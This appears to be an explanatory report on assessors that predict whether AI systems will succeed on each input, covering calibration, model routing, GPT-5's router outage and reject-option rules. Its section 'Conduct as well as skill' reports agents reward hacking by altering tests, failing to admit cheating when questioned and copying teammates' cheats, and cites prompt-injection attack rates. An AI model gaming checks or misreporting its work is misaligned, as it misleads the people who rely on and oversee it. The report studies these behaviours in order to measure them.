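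The two faults need different remedies. If the same gap appears in fresh data, the builder can remove the calibration loss by lowering these forecasts to 70%. This won't help separate the 70 receipts from the 30, which requires more informative features or a better way for the assessor to use the ones it has.

### Tests on language tasks and images

In *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) applied assessors to more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the assessors predicted success on individual instances better than the models' own confidence did, and the approach worked across models of different sizes.

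On a collection this varied, however, an assessor can do well without knowing much about individual instances. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used records of past BIG-bench experiments to predict a model's score on a whole task. The inputs were the model's family and number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On a random split of the records, a small neural network's predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the scores (measured by *R*²). Much of a model's success on BIG-bench is therefore predictable from the task alone, once similar models have attempted it.

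Combining tasks of different difficulty can greatly raise an assessor's AUROC. Suppose a system gets 95% of instances right on one task and 5% on another of the same size. An assessor that predicts a 95% chance of success for every instance of the easy task and 5% for every instance of the hard one has an AUROC of 0.95 over both tasks combined, but only 0.5 within each. To show that an assessor can distinguish between instances of the same task, testers also need to compute its AUROC within each task.

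In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) avoid this problem by building assessors for image classifiers on one task at a time. They ran each classifier on a held-out set of labelled images and marked every prediction 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A second neural network then learned to predict the mark from the image alone. They deliberately trained the classifiers to be inaccurate so that there would be many errors to predict. The classifiers were right 64% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 20% on SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers.

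To test the assessor, Totakura and Chakraborty measured the classifier's accuracy on only the test images for which the assessor forecast the highest chance of success. They compared the assessor with several measures of the classifier's own uncertainty, including its maximum class probability, and tried averaging that probability with the assessor's forecast. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the accuracy that perfect forecasts would achieve, calculated here from the classifier's overall accuracy of 64.08%.

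| Images kept | Classifier's confidence | Assessor | Average of both | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.30% | 99.99% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 70% | 90.87% | 91.51% | 92.54% | 91.54% |
| 80% | 78.76% | 80.07% | 81.10% | 80.10% |
| 90% | 70.19% | 71.17% | 72.19% | 71.20% |

Some of these figures are impossible. The classifier gets about 6,408 of the 10,000 test images right. Keeping 70% leaves 7,000 images, so even if they include all 6,408, the accuracy cannot exceed 91.54%. The combined method's 92.54% would require about 6,478 correct images, 70 more than the classifier gets right on the whole test set.

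The assessor's own results almost exactly equal the limit, exceeding it only on SVHN, by a few hundredths of a point. On CIFAR-100, with half of the images kept, its figure is 46.31%, and perfect forecasts would give 46.32%. It would be remarkable to predict a classifier's failures almost perfectly from the image alone. Given the impossible figures beside these results, a mistake in the calculation is more likely.

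In another experiment, Totakura and Chakraborty used the assessor to decide which machine-made labels were reliable enough to add to a classifier's training data. The gains were more modest. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images labelled by people, accuracy reached 47.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best rival method. The test was also harder, because the assessor had only half of the 5,000 labelled images to learn from. *MetaErr* clearly shows how to build an assessor for a single system, but its headline figures are not good evidence of how well such an assessor works.

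### Choosing what to predict

A builder also has to decide which score the assessor should learn to predict. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to estimate households' daily energy use and wants to advise customers only when the estimate's squared error is likely to be small. The obvious approach is to train the assessor on squared errors, but the company could also train it on a different measure of error, a proxy, and convert its predictions into squared errors afterwards.

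The study compared the two approaches on 20 datasets, ten for predicting a quantity, such as a house price, and ten for sorting cases into two classes. For each dataset, the researchers trained 255 versions of tree-based systems and recorded their results on test instances. They then trained one assessor on the target measure and another on the proxy. They judged the assessors by Spearman's correlation, which measures how well the predicted order of the instances, from smallest to largest error, matches the actual order.

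For quantities, the most successful proxy was the logistic loss, which rises quickly for small errors and levels off for large ones. If an error is *k* times the system's average absolute error, the loss is

(3<sup>*k*</sup> − 1) / (3<sup>*k*</sup> + 1)

An average error therefore has a loss of 0.5, an error twice as large has a loss of 0.8, and the loss cannot exceed 1. With XGBoost as the assessor, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues subtracted the number of datasets where the proxy did significantly worse from the number where it did significantly better. The result was +8 out of 10 when the target was squared error and +3 when it was absolute error. Other types of assessor showed similar patterns, although the gains in correlation were smaller than one might expect from these counts.

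Outliers may explain the result. In a dataset on the effort needed for software projects, a few projects had actual values near 14,000, while the systems predicted between 4,000 and 10,000. An error ten times the average has a squared loss 100 times that of an average error. If the assessor's training also squares its own mistakes, as ordinary linear regression does, then missing that loss entirely adds 10,000 times as much to its training loss as missing the loss of an average error. When the assessor predicts the logistic loss instead of the squared loss, the ratio is only about four. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that outliers often result from chance, which no feature could predict, so an assessor that concentrates on them learns less about the ordinary errors it could have predicted.

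Their results on classification complicate this explanation. The best proxy there was the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct class. Training on it outperformed training directly on the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, on eight of the ten datasets. But the logarithmic score gives extreme failures more weight than the quadratic score does. When the probability of the correct class falls from 10% to 1%, the logarithmic score drops by 2.3 and the quadratic score by 0.34. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that classifiers' scores may penalise such failures too little, whereas squared errors penalise outliers too much. Both explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the results and did not test either one separately.

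A more informative proxy is not necessarily better. A signed error shows whether an estimate was too high or too low, which an absolute error does not, yet assessors trained on signed errors were worse at predicting the size of an error. Suppose a system values a group of similar houses, overestimating half of them by €20,000 and underestimating the rest by €20,000. An assessor trained on signed errors will predict an error of about zero for every house, because the two halves cancel out, while one trained on absolute errors will predict €20,000.

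Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the instances, so it can miss errors that arise when a prediction is converted from one measure to another. Suppose an error is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The expected absolute error is 5, and squaring it gives 25, but the expected squared error is 50. An assessor trained on absolute errors could therefore rank households correctly while predicting half the true squared error for each. The energy company could still use that ranking to advise the 100 households with the most reliable estimates, but if it advised every household whose predicted squared error was below a fixed limit, it would include many that it meant to leave out.

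## The leader who knows each member's strengths

An organisation with several systems can use an assessor to pick one for each instance, which is called routing. Lolaev and colleagues compare the assessor to the leader of a group, who has to give each task to one member and check the finished work. An experienced leader probably knows which tasks each member can complete, and what kind of error each is likely to make on a particular task.

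In this comparison, the members are the systems, the tasks are the instances, and the leader's experience is the set of past error records used to train the assessor. The leader's decision is the choice to send each instance to the system with the smallest predicted error, or to reject it if even that error is too large. If the correct answer becomes known later, the organisation adds it to the records and trains the assessor further.

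Lolaev and colleagues contrast this approach with AutoML, software that tries many models on a dataset and usually recommends the one with the best average performance. AutoML resembles a manager who hires one person to do everything. An assessor allows a separate choice of system for each instance, but this helps only if the systems are good at different things.

### Where the comparison breaks down

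A colleague changes little from one day to the next, but a company that sells access to a model can replace it overnight and keep the name. The assessor's records then describe a system that no longer runs. The new version may be better on average and still fail on instances that the old one handled well.

A leader can also guess a lot about a new colleague, because people tend to fail in familiar ways. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, but a language model that can do the first may fail at the second, as in the example from Vafa and colleagues. Lolaev and colleagues mention image classifiers that read a slightly altered stop sign as a 45 km/h speed limit, a mistake no human driver would make. An assessor can predict such failures only if its training records contain similar ones, so someone must already have tested for them.

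Leaders usually see the finished work, but an assessor learns from the result only if somebody finds out the right answer. One task Lolaev and colleagues used was predicting how many comments a blog post would attract, where the true number eventually becomes known without extra work. In contrast, a summary of a legal contract may never be checked.

Even when the results come back, they cover only the system that processed the instance. If an assessor wrongly forecasts that one receipt reader will fail on handwriting, that reader receives no handwritten receipts, so no new record can correct the forecast. The owner can prevent this by sending some instances to a system that the assessor did not recommend, which causes some extra errors, or by paying to run every system on a sample of instances.

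### How good the leader has to be

Suppose there are two equally common types of instance. System A succeeds on 80% of each type, while system B succeeds on 95% of type 1 and 40% of type 2. B's average is 67.5%, so an owner who has to use one system for everything should choose A. A leader who always recognises the type gives type 1 to B and type 2 to A, which raises the success rate to (95% + 80%) / 2, or 87.5%.

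Now suppose that the leader misjudges the type of a fraction *e* of the instances, whichever type they are. A type 1 instance that goes to A by mistake has a success rate 15 points lower than it should. A type 2 instance that goes to B loses 40 points. The average loss is 27.5 points per misjudged instance, so the overall success rate is

0.875 − 0.275*e*

The group's success rate falls to 0.80 when *e* = 0.075 / 0.275, or about 27%. If the leader gets the type right 70% of the time, the group succeeds on 79.25% of instances, and the owner would do slightly better to give everything to A, even though the leader is much more accurate than a coin toss.

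The leader could avoid this loss by taking the uncertainty into account. If *p* is the probability that an instance is of type 1, B is the better choice only when

0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) > 0.80

which requires *p* to be above about 73%. A leader who is right 70% of the time, and gives 70% as the probability, would never be sure enough to use B. The success rate would stay at 80%. In this example, an assessor with calibrated forecasts can't do worse on average than always using A, even if it can barely tell the types apart. An overconfident one can.

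An assessor can rank each system's instances well and still cause bad routing, because a router compares forecasts across systems. For example, an assessor might forecast B's chances exactly right but give A a 35% chance on every instance instead of 80%. It ranks B's instances as well as is possible from their type, and A's successes have no pattern to find. But B's forecast is always higher than A's, so the router sends every instance to B and the success rate drops to 67.5%.

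A larger group makes a mistaken choice more likely. Suppose the best system succeeds on 80% of instances and nine others, with no particular strengths, succeed on 70%. On each instance, each of the nine has a 10% chance of mistakenly getting a higher forecast than the best system. If these mistakes are independent, at least one of the nine has a higher forecast on 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 61%, of instances. The overall success rate is then about 74%, lower than the 80% from always using the best system.

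### Selected systems on 29 datasets

Lolaev and colleagues tested selection on small neural networks. For each dataset, they trained a set of networks with randomly chosen sizes and training settings, then trained an assessor to predict the networks' errors. The assessor's inputs included each network's settings and its results on data it had not trained on. For each new instance, the "selected system" was the network with the lowest predicted error. The "best system" was the single network with the best average record, used for every instance.

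The table counts the datasets on which selection did better or worse than the best system, before the paper's error-correction method changed any outputs. For datasets with two classes, the table uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on each class. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Task | Datasets | Selection better | Level | Selection worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
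| Predicting a quantity | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Two classes | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| More than two classes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 29 | 6 | 2 | 21 |

Some of the losses are large. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best network was right 95.0% of the time and the selected networks 76.3%, so the selected networks made nearly five times as many errors. On a dataset of beans, the difference was only 0.04 points. The clearest gain came on one of the quantity datasets, where selection cut the mean absolute error from 6.99 to 5.10.

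Selection beat the worst network on 28 of the 29 datasets and tied with it on the other, so the assessors had learned something. But the worst network was easy to beat, since it did no better than guessing on any of the two-class datasets.

Lolaev and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had adjusted calibration only for error correction, not for selecting systems. This is plausible because a router needs forecasts that are comparable across systems, but they did not test it by calibrating the assessor for selection and repeating the comparison. Other causes are also possible. For example, the networks all had a single hidden layer and learned from the same data, so they may have differed more in overall quality than in what they were good at. In that case even a perfect leader would have gained little, and every misjudgement would have sent work to a weaker network.

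The assessors also learned signed errors, so the selection rule may have favoured systems whose errors cancelled out, as with the overvalued and undervalued houses. The results do not support using this kind of assessor to choose a system for each instance, though the approach might still work with a better calibrated assessor and a more varied group of systems.

### From solvers to language models

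Computer scientists have studied the leader's problem for half a century under the name of algorithm selection. John Rice set it out in 1976 in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. Take an instance *x*, compute some features *f*(*x*), and let a rule *S* choose an algorithm from them. The goal is to find the rule that makes the performance

*p*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*)

as high as possible over the instances that matter. Rice's rule may name an algorithm directly, without a forecast for any of them. An assessor estimates *p* for each candidate and leaves the choice to a separate step.

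SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown described in 2008, chose among solvers for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The fastest solver on one formula may be far too slow on another. SATzilla predicted each solver's running time from quickly computed features of the formula, such as its numbers of variables and clauses, and ran the solver it predicted would finish first. It won three gold medals at the 2007 competition for satisfiability solvers.

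The conditions were favourable because the solvers had very different strengths and a bad choice wasted time instead of producing a wrong answer. By contrast, a person who sends a medical question to the wrong language model may get a fluent but wrong answer and never find out that another model would have answered correctly.

A router for language models usually estimates the probability *p̂* that each model will answer a question correctly, then picks the highest. It can also take cost into account. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use the score

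*U* = (1 − *λ*)*p̂* − *λc*

where *c* is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* is the weight that the user puts on cost. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, a small model costs 0.05 and a large one costs 1. On an easy question, with success probabilities of 95% and 97%, the small model scores 0.75 and the large one 0.58. On a hard question, with probabilities of 30% and 80%, they score 0.23 and 0.44. The router therefore saves the large model for the hard question, much as a leader wouldn't ask the most expensive specialist to do the filing.

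### Routers against the best single model

A router's value depends on how it compares with using the best single model for everything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMRouterBench*, using 33 models and 21 datasets. In one half of the study, the routers chose among 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each. Some of these models led in mathematics and others in programming or logic. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the resulting averages over the datasets.

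| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% |
| Avengers | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.64% |

Four of the five routers beat the best single model, by up to 3.9 points, while RouterDC fell 6.7 points short of it. None beat a lookup table that sends all questions from a dataset to the model most accurate on that dataset. Li and colleagues chose both the best single model and the table's entries in hindsight, which gives these two baselines a slight advantage. Even so, the comparison suggests that the routers mostly recognise the kind of question, such as mathematics or code, and gain little from the details of individual questions. Avengers works roughly this way, grouping similar questions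 and using the model with the best record on each group.

In the other half of the study, the routers chose among 13 leading models of 2025, of which GPT-5 was the best on average. The best routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. These figures come from each router's best settings, so a buyer who has to fix the settings in advance may get less. Several routers did not beat GPT-5. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate, but it used its own pool of models, so part of the shortfall may come from weaker models rather than poor choices among them.

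Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, the top five were within 0.22 points of one another, and even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. One of the simplest methods, *k*-nearest neighbours, finds the training questions most similar to the new one and uses whichever model did best on them. It came within 0.4 points of the leader on every benchmark.

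The routers fell short most on questions that few models could answer. On one benchmark, with nine models, questions that at most three models got right made up 14% of the total but 65% of the routers' shortfall. Lu and colleagues found that on such questions the routers still favoured the models that were strongest overall, while the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. The routers were like a leader who knows who the best all-rounder is but not who can do a particular job. Li and colleagues found something similar with Avengers, which picked a correct model 24.6% of the time on questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. A random pick would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so Avengers did only modestly better than chance.

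Part of the gap to a perfect choice may be impossible to close. If 20 models guess independently at a question with four options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right, and a perfect chooser would then be scored as correct. To check for such luck, Lu and colleagues ran the nine models ten times on each question and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. The perfect chooser's accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained, so one-off luck explains little of it. But a model that picks the same option every time for no good reason would still count as correct if that option happened to be right, and no router could be expected to foresee that from the question.

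Lu and colleagues trained eight routers on about 300,000 questions instead of 23,000, with larger language encoders and more thorough training, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest that routers may need part of each model's attempt as input before choosing a model. That could work, but such a router would no longer be an assessor, and the user would have to pay for several models to start answering every question.

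For now, routing seems to help in practice mostly by recognising broad types of task and by saving money on easy tasks. An owner with one clearly superior model and no concern about cost has little reason to add a router.

### GPT-5's broken router

OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mass audience in August 2025 with a router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants of the model (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. On launch day, part of the router failed. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the autoswitcher was out of service "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

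The answers users received from GPT-5 depended on which variant the router used, so GPT-5 could seem worse to them that afternoon even though the models themselves had not become worse. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced Altman's full list of remedies. OpenAI would change the router's decision boundary so that users got "the right model more often", which implies that some prompts had been going to the wrong variant even when the router was running. It would also show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier for users to switch on the thinking mode.

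This was an outage, so it is weak evidence about how well the router judged prompts when it worked. But it does show that a router is one more component that can fail, affecting every user behind it at once, a risk that a benchmark average leaves out. If users can't see which model answered, they can't easily tell whether a bad answer came from the router's choice or from a bad model.

The launch also changed the members of the group overnight. Altman's list included letting paying subscribers keep using GPT-4o, an older model. People who had spent months learning its strengths could not assume that GPT-5 shared any of them.

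### Conduct as well as skill

The routers in these benchmarks choose by correctness and cost. Those criteria may be enough for a question with a known answer. But many models now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by editing files, running programs or using websites. An agent can pass the final check without doing the job, for instance by altering the test meant to evaluate its work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

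Suppose agent X passes the automatic tests on 90% of programming tasks, 50% honestly and 40% by cheating, while agent Y passes 70%, all honestly. An assessor that learned only from the test results would predict 90% for X and 70% for Y, so the router would choose X, even though X really completes only 50% of the tasks. For the router to choose correctly, the builder has to record how each agent passed, or at least use a score that cheating can't raise.

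AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures the cheating rates of agents across 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so knowing a model's developer is a poor substitute for a record of the model itself. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, also lists rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

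Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. A gap like the one between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be due to chance. But the rates are averages, so they don't show which tasks lead a model to cheat.

A good record on one kind of conduct also does not guarantee a good record on another. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The Chinese report puts two Gemini 4 models at the top of that ranking, ahead of the Claude models. Attackers succeeded against the two Gemini models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

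Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. They placed each model in a small team where a scripted teammate caused trouble, and scored it only on tasks it could solve alone. Grok 4.7, which cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs, passed every test of reporting a teammate's misconduct. When the models had to take over from a weaker model that had cheated or left a false record, Grok 4.7 scored 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64%. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures do not contradict each other, but a leader who summed up either model as honest or dishonest would assign some of this work badly.

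Skill only partly predicts these differences. Wu and colleagues found that general capability predicted much of a model's overall score as a teammate, yet models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes a similar finding from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests: a model's cheating depends substantially on how developers train it, not just on its raw ability. GPT-5 models mostly cheated by attacking other systems and searching the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. Lolaev and colleagues expect an experienced leader to have similar knowledge of the kind of errors each member makes.

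A human leader might ask team members about their conduct. The institute (AISI) tried asking models, and reports that they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. An assessor therefore has to judge conduct, like skill, from what agents did.

Those records may still mislead if they come only from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

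In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An assessor can take account of this only if its builder gives it a description of both the task and what the agent has seen other agents do.

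## Refusing an input before the system runs

A router is useful only if at least one of its systems is likely to succeed. If none is, the owner may do better to run none of them and give the instance to a person. Computer scientists call this rejection, or the reject option, and worked out when to use it decades before anyone proposed assessors.

### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow published a study of machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Bad printing and electrical noise can make one character look like another, so Chow let the machine reject characters that were too ambiguous. He assigned a loss to each outcome and derived the rule with the lowest expected loss. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints this paper and its 1970 sequel.

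Say that a wrong answer costs *C*, referring the instance to a person costs *H*, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, using it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Using the system is therefore cheaper than referral when

(1 − *p*)*C* < *H*

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *H*/*C*

With *C* = 100 and *H* = 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. If the system handles an instance with a 97% chance of success, the expected cost is 3, so the owner should use the system. With a 90% chance, the expected cost is 10, twice the cost of referral, so the owner should refer the instance even though the system would probably get it right.

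The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong answer costs 10 instead of 100, the threshold drops to 50%. If it costs 5,000, the threshold is 99.9%, and the owner would need thousands of marked cases to check that forecasts this high are accurate. Some mistakes are also worse than others. Chow pointed out that reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9.

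The simple rule assumes the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a small "junior" model that can hand its work to a stronger "senior" one, which may also fail. If the senior succeeds with probability *q*, referral costs *H* + (1 − *q*)*C* on average, and the threshold falls to *q* − *H*/*C*. With *q* = 90% and the same costs as before, the owner should use the junior when its chance of success is above 85%.

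A clinic may be unable to put a price on referral but know that its doctor has time to read 20 scans a day. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best policy then has the same form as Chow's, which is to refuse the instances whose expected loss is above some cut-off. If all errors are equally costly, the clinic should send the doctor the 20 scans on which the system is least likely to succeed. This policy needs only a good ranking of the scans, whereas Chow's rule needs correct probabilities. If an assessor forecasts a 96% chance of success for instances that succeed 85% of the time, Chow's rule accepts them at an average cost of 15 each, when referral would have cost 5.

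### Before the run or after the answer

Chow's machine decided whether to reject a signal only after comparing it with every possible character. Many later methods also run the system first and discard its answer if the system's confidence is too low. An assessor applies the rejection rule to a forecast made before the system runs.

Refusing an input early saves the cost of running the system. If a run costs *r*, the owner should start it only when *r* + (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *H*. With *r* = 1, this raises the threshold for *p* from 95% to 96%. Once the system has answered, the owner has already spent *r*, so the threshold for discarding the answer is still 95%. But each discarded answer costs 6, with 1 for the run and 5 for the referral.

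Early refusal also means there is no wrong answer for anyone to use by accident. Refusing early matters most when the run itself has effects. If an agent has already deleted files or sent an email, rejecting its final report does not undo that.

The disadvantage is that the assessor has less information. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that a filter in front of a system can work with any system and is simple to add, but often rejects less well because it cannot always use the system's mistakes. Such filters typically handle only novelty, or instances unlike the training data, such as a receipt in an unfamiliar alphabet. They seldom handle ambiguity, where the kind of instance is familiar but the system still cannot recover the right answer, as with a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

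An assessor can learn from the system's observed results, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, and this removes part of the disadvantage. It still cannot predict how the system will interpret a particular smudge, which a check after the run might reveal. An owner can use both methods, refusing hopeless instances first and then checking the answers to the rest.

### A first test on language models

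*Reject Before You Run*, by Zhou and colleagues, appears to be the first test of an assessor on language models. It used a random forest as the assessor and the data-wrangling records described earlier, which cover 119 tasks. The language models were four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and 22 Google models.

On the GPT-3 test records, the assessor's AUROC was 0.916. GPT-3's own confidence, the probability it gave its output, reached 0.929 but is available only after the model has run. The assessor made about 1,450 simple comparisons per forecast, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a model with billions of parameters. The difference in AUROC was 0.007 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.027 for the largest, where each refusal saves the most computation.

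As on BIG-bench, mixing easy and hard cases probably raises this AUROC. The largest GPT-3 model got 56% of answers right with one worked example in the prompt and almost 90% with ten, so an assessor can get a fairly good AUROC by counting the examples.

Zhou and colleagues then tried a refusal rule, rejecting every GPT-3 instance to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success.

| Assessor's decision | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right |
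|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5,114 | 226 |
| Accept | 6,004 | 13,481 |

The rule refused 5,340 instances, about 22% of the total, and 5,114 of them were true failures. That is 46% of all failures, so the rule still accepted more than half of them. GPT-3's success rate was 69% on the accepted instances, compared with 55% over the whole table. The table's four counts add up to 24,825, slightly more than the 24,604 test instances reported in the paper, but the difference is too small to affect these conclusions.

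A 1% threshold is suitable for saving computation but not for preventing costly errors. By Chow's rule, this threshold would be right only if a referral cost 99% as much as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer cost 100 and a referral cost 5, using GPT-3 for every instance in the table would cost about 45 per instance. Refusing instances below the 1% threshold would reduce this to 25, while referring every instance to a person would cost 5.

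The rule was too strict even as a way to save computation. If the forecasts had been calibrated, fewer than 54 of the 5,340 refused instances would have succeeded on average, but 226 (4.2%) did, so the owner lost one correct answer for about every 24 runs saved. If wrong answers do no harm, that trade is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth less than about 24 runs. A 1% threshold on calibrated forecasts, by contrast, would suit answers worth 100 runs.

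The assessor's Brier score was worse than that of GPT-3's own confidence, at 0.135 compared with 0.110. Calibration loss accounts for 0.019 of the 0.025 difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest correcting the forecasts afterwards with isotonic regression, which adjusts probabilities to match observed success rates without reversing their order.

### How much work the system can keep

An accuracy-rejection curve shows every possible compromise between accuracy and the number of instances the system handles, whereas a single threshold shows only one. To draw the curve, a tester refuses the instance with the lowest success probability, calculates the system's accuracy on the rest, then refuses the next lowest, and so on.

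The five receipts from the start of the report had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the system read the first, second and fourth correctly. They give this curve:

| Receipts refused | Receipts kept | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The second refusal lowers accuracy because it removes a receipt that the system read correctly but the assessor had underrated. An owner who needs 75% accuracy can let the system handle four of the five receipts, but one who needs 90% can use it for only two.

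PredictaBoard, the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, measures this share as the "predictably valid region". It scores each language model together with an assessor, because ranking assessors alone would favour models that always fail and are therefore perfectly predictable. The initial experiments paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which combined four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three standard learning methods. All the assessors learned from one part of MMLU-Pro, and the results below come from another.

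Most of these assessors ranked questions little better than chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The table shows the results for the leading pair, which used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The last column shows what perfect forecasts would allow, calculated here from the model's overall accuracy of about 75%.

| Required accuracy | Share of questions usable | With perfect forecasts |
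|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 94% |
| 90% | 22% | 83% |
| 95% | 0% | 79% |

The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because the requirement was only five points above the model's average accuracy. To meet it, the assessor refused 19% of the questions, more than half of which GPT-4o would have answered correctly. To reach 90% accuracy, the assessor had to refuse 78% of the questions, and GPT-4o would have answered about 71% of those correctly.

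The best pair of model and assessor depends on the accuracy required. With a slightly different assessor, the same GPT-4o model could handle 5% of the questions at 95% accuracy, but only 16% at 90%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o could handle 85% of the questions at 80% accuracy, more than the leading pair, but 19% at 90%. On a benchmark that the assessors had not trained on, the shares were lower.

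Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the leading assessor's worst misjudgements. Of the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, those the assessor rated lowest were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For example, it gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of correctly answering a long question about a shop owner who took cash to Canada. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those the assessor rated highest were short, and many looked easy. The assessor may have learned that long legal questions are usually hard, which is useful on average but does not show which of them GPT-4o can answer.

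Even with an ideal assessor, whose probabilities of failure are correct, the last errors take more refusals to remove than the first. Chow showed in 1970 that slightly lowering the tolerated chance of failure from *t* removes about *t* errors for each extra refusal in this case. Removing one error therefore takes about two more refusals when *t* is 50% and about 20 when *t* is 5%. At 5%, the system would have handled about 19 of those 20 inputs correctly.

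A tester who draws the curve already knows which answers were right and can pick the best cut-off in hindsight, but an owner has to choose one in advance from older marked cases, and it may work less well on new ones. *CUSP* (2026), a study of uncertainty in groups of AI models, similarly notes that a high area under this curve, a common summary score, does not by itself show that a refusal policy works in use.

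### Average accuracy and the chance on one instance

A system that is 90% accurate on the instances it accepts may have a much lower chance of success on some of them, because easy instances can raise the average.

Suppose a system receives 100 instances. It has a 99% chance of success on 60 of them, 90% on another 20 and 60% on the last 20. The assessor knows these probabilities exactly, and the costs are again 100 for an error and 5 for a referral. Chow's rule accepts only the 60 easiest instances and refers the other 40. The expected cost is 60 for errors and 200 for referrals, or 260 in total.

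Now suppose that the owner instead asks the system to handle as many instances as possible while keeping its average accuracy at 95%. The system can take the 60 easiest instances and the next 20, because its average accuracy over those 80 is 96.75%. It can also take four of the hardest, which bring the average down to exactly 95%. The system then handles 84 instances, including four that it has a 40% chance each of getting wrong.

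| Policy | Instances accepted | Average accuracy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everything | 0 | – | 500 |
| Accept only above 95% | 60 | 99% | 260 |
| Accept as many as possible at a 95% average | 84 | 95% | 500 |
| Accept everything | 100 | 89.4% | 1,060 |

The policy with a 95% average costs as much as referring everything to a person, even though the system handles most instances. This always happens when the average target equals Chow's threshold and the owner accepts as many instances as the target allows. An average error rate of 5% costs 5 per accepted instance, the same as a referral.

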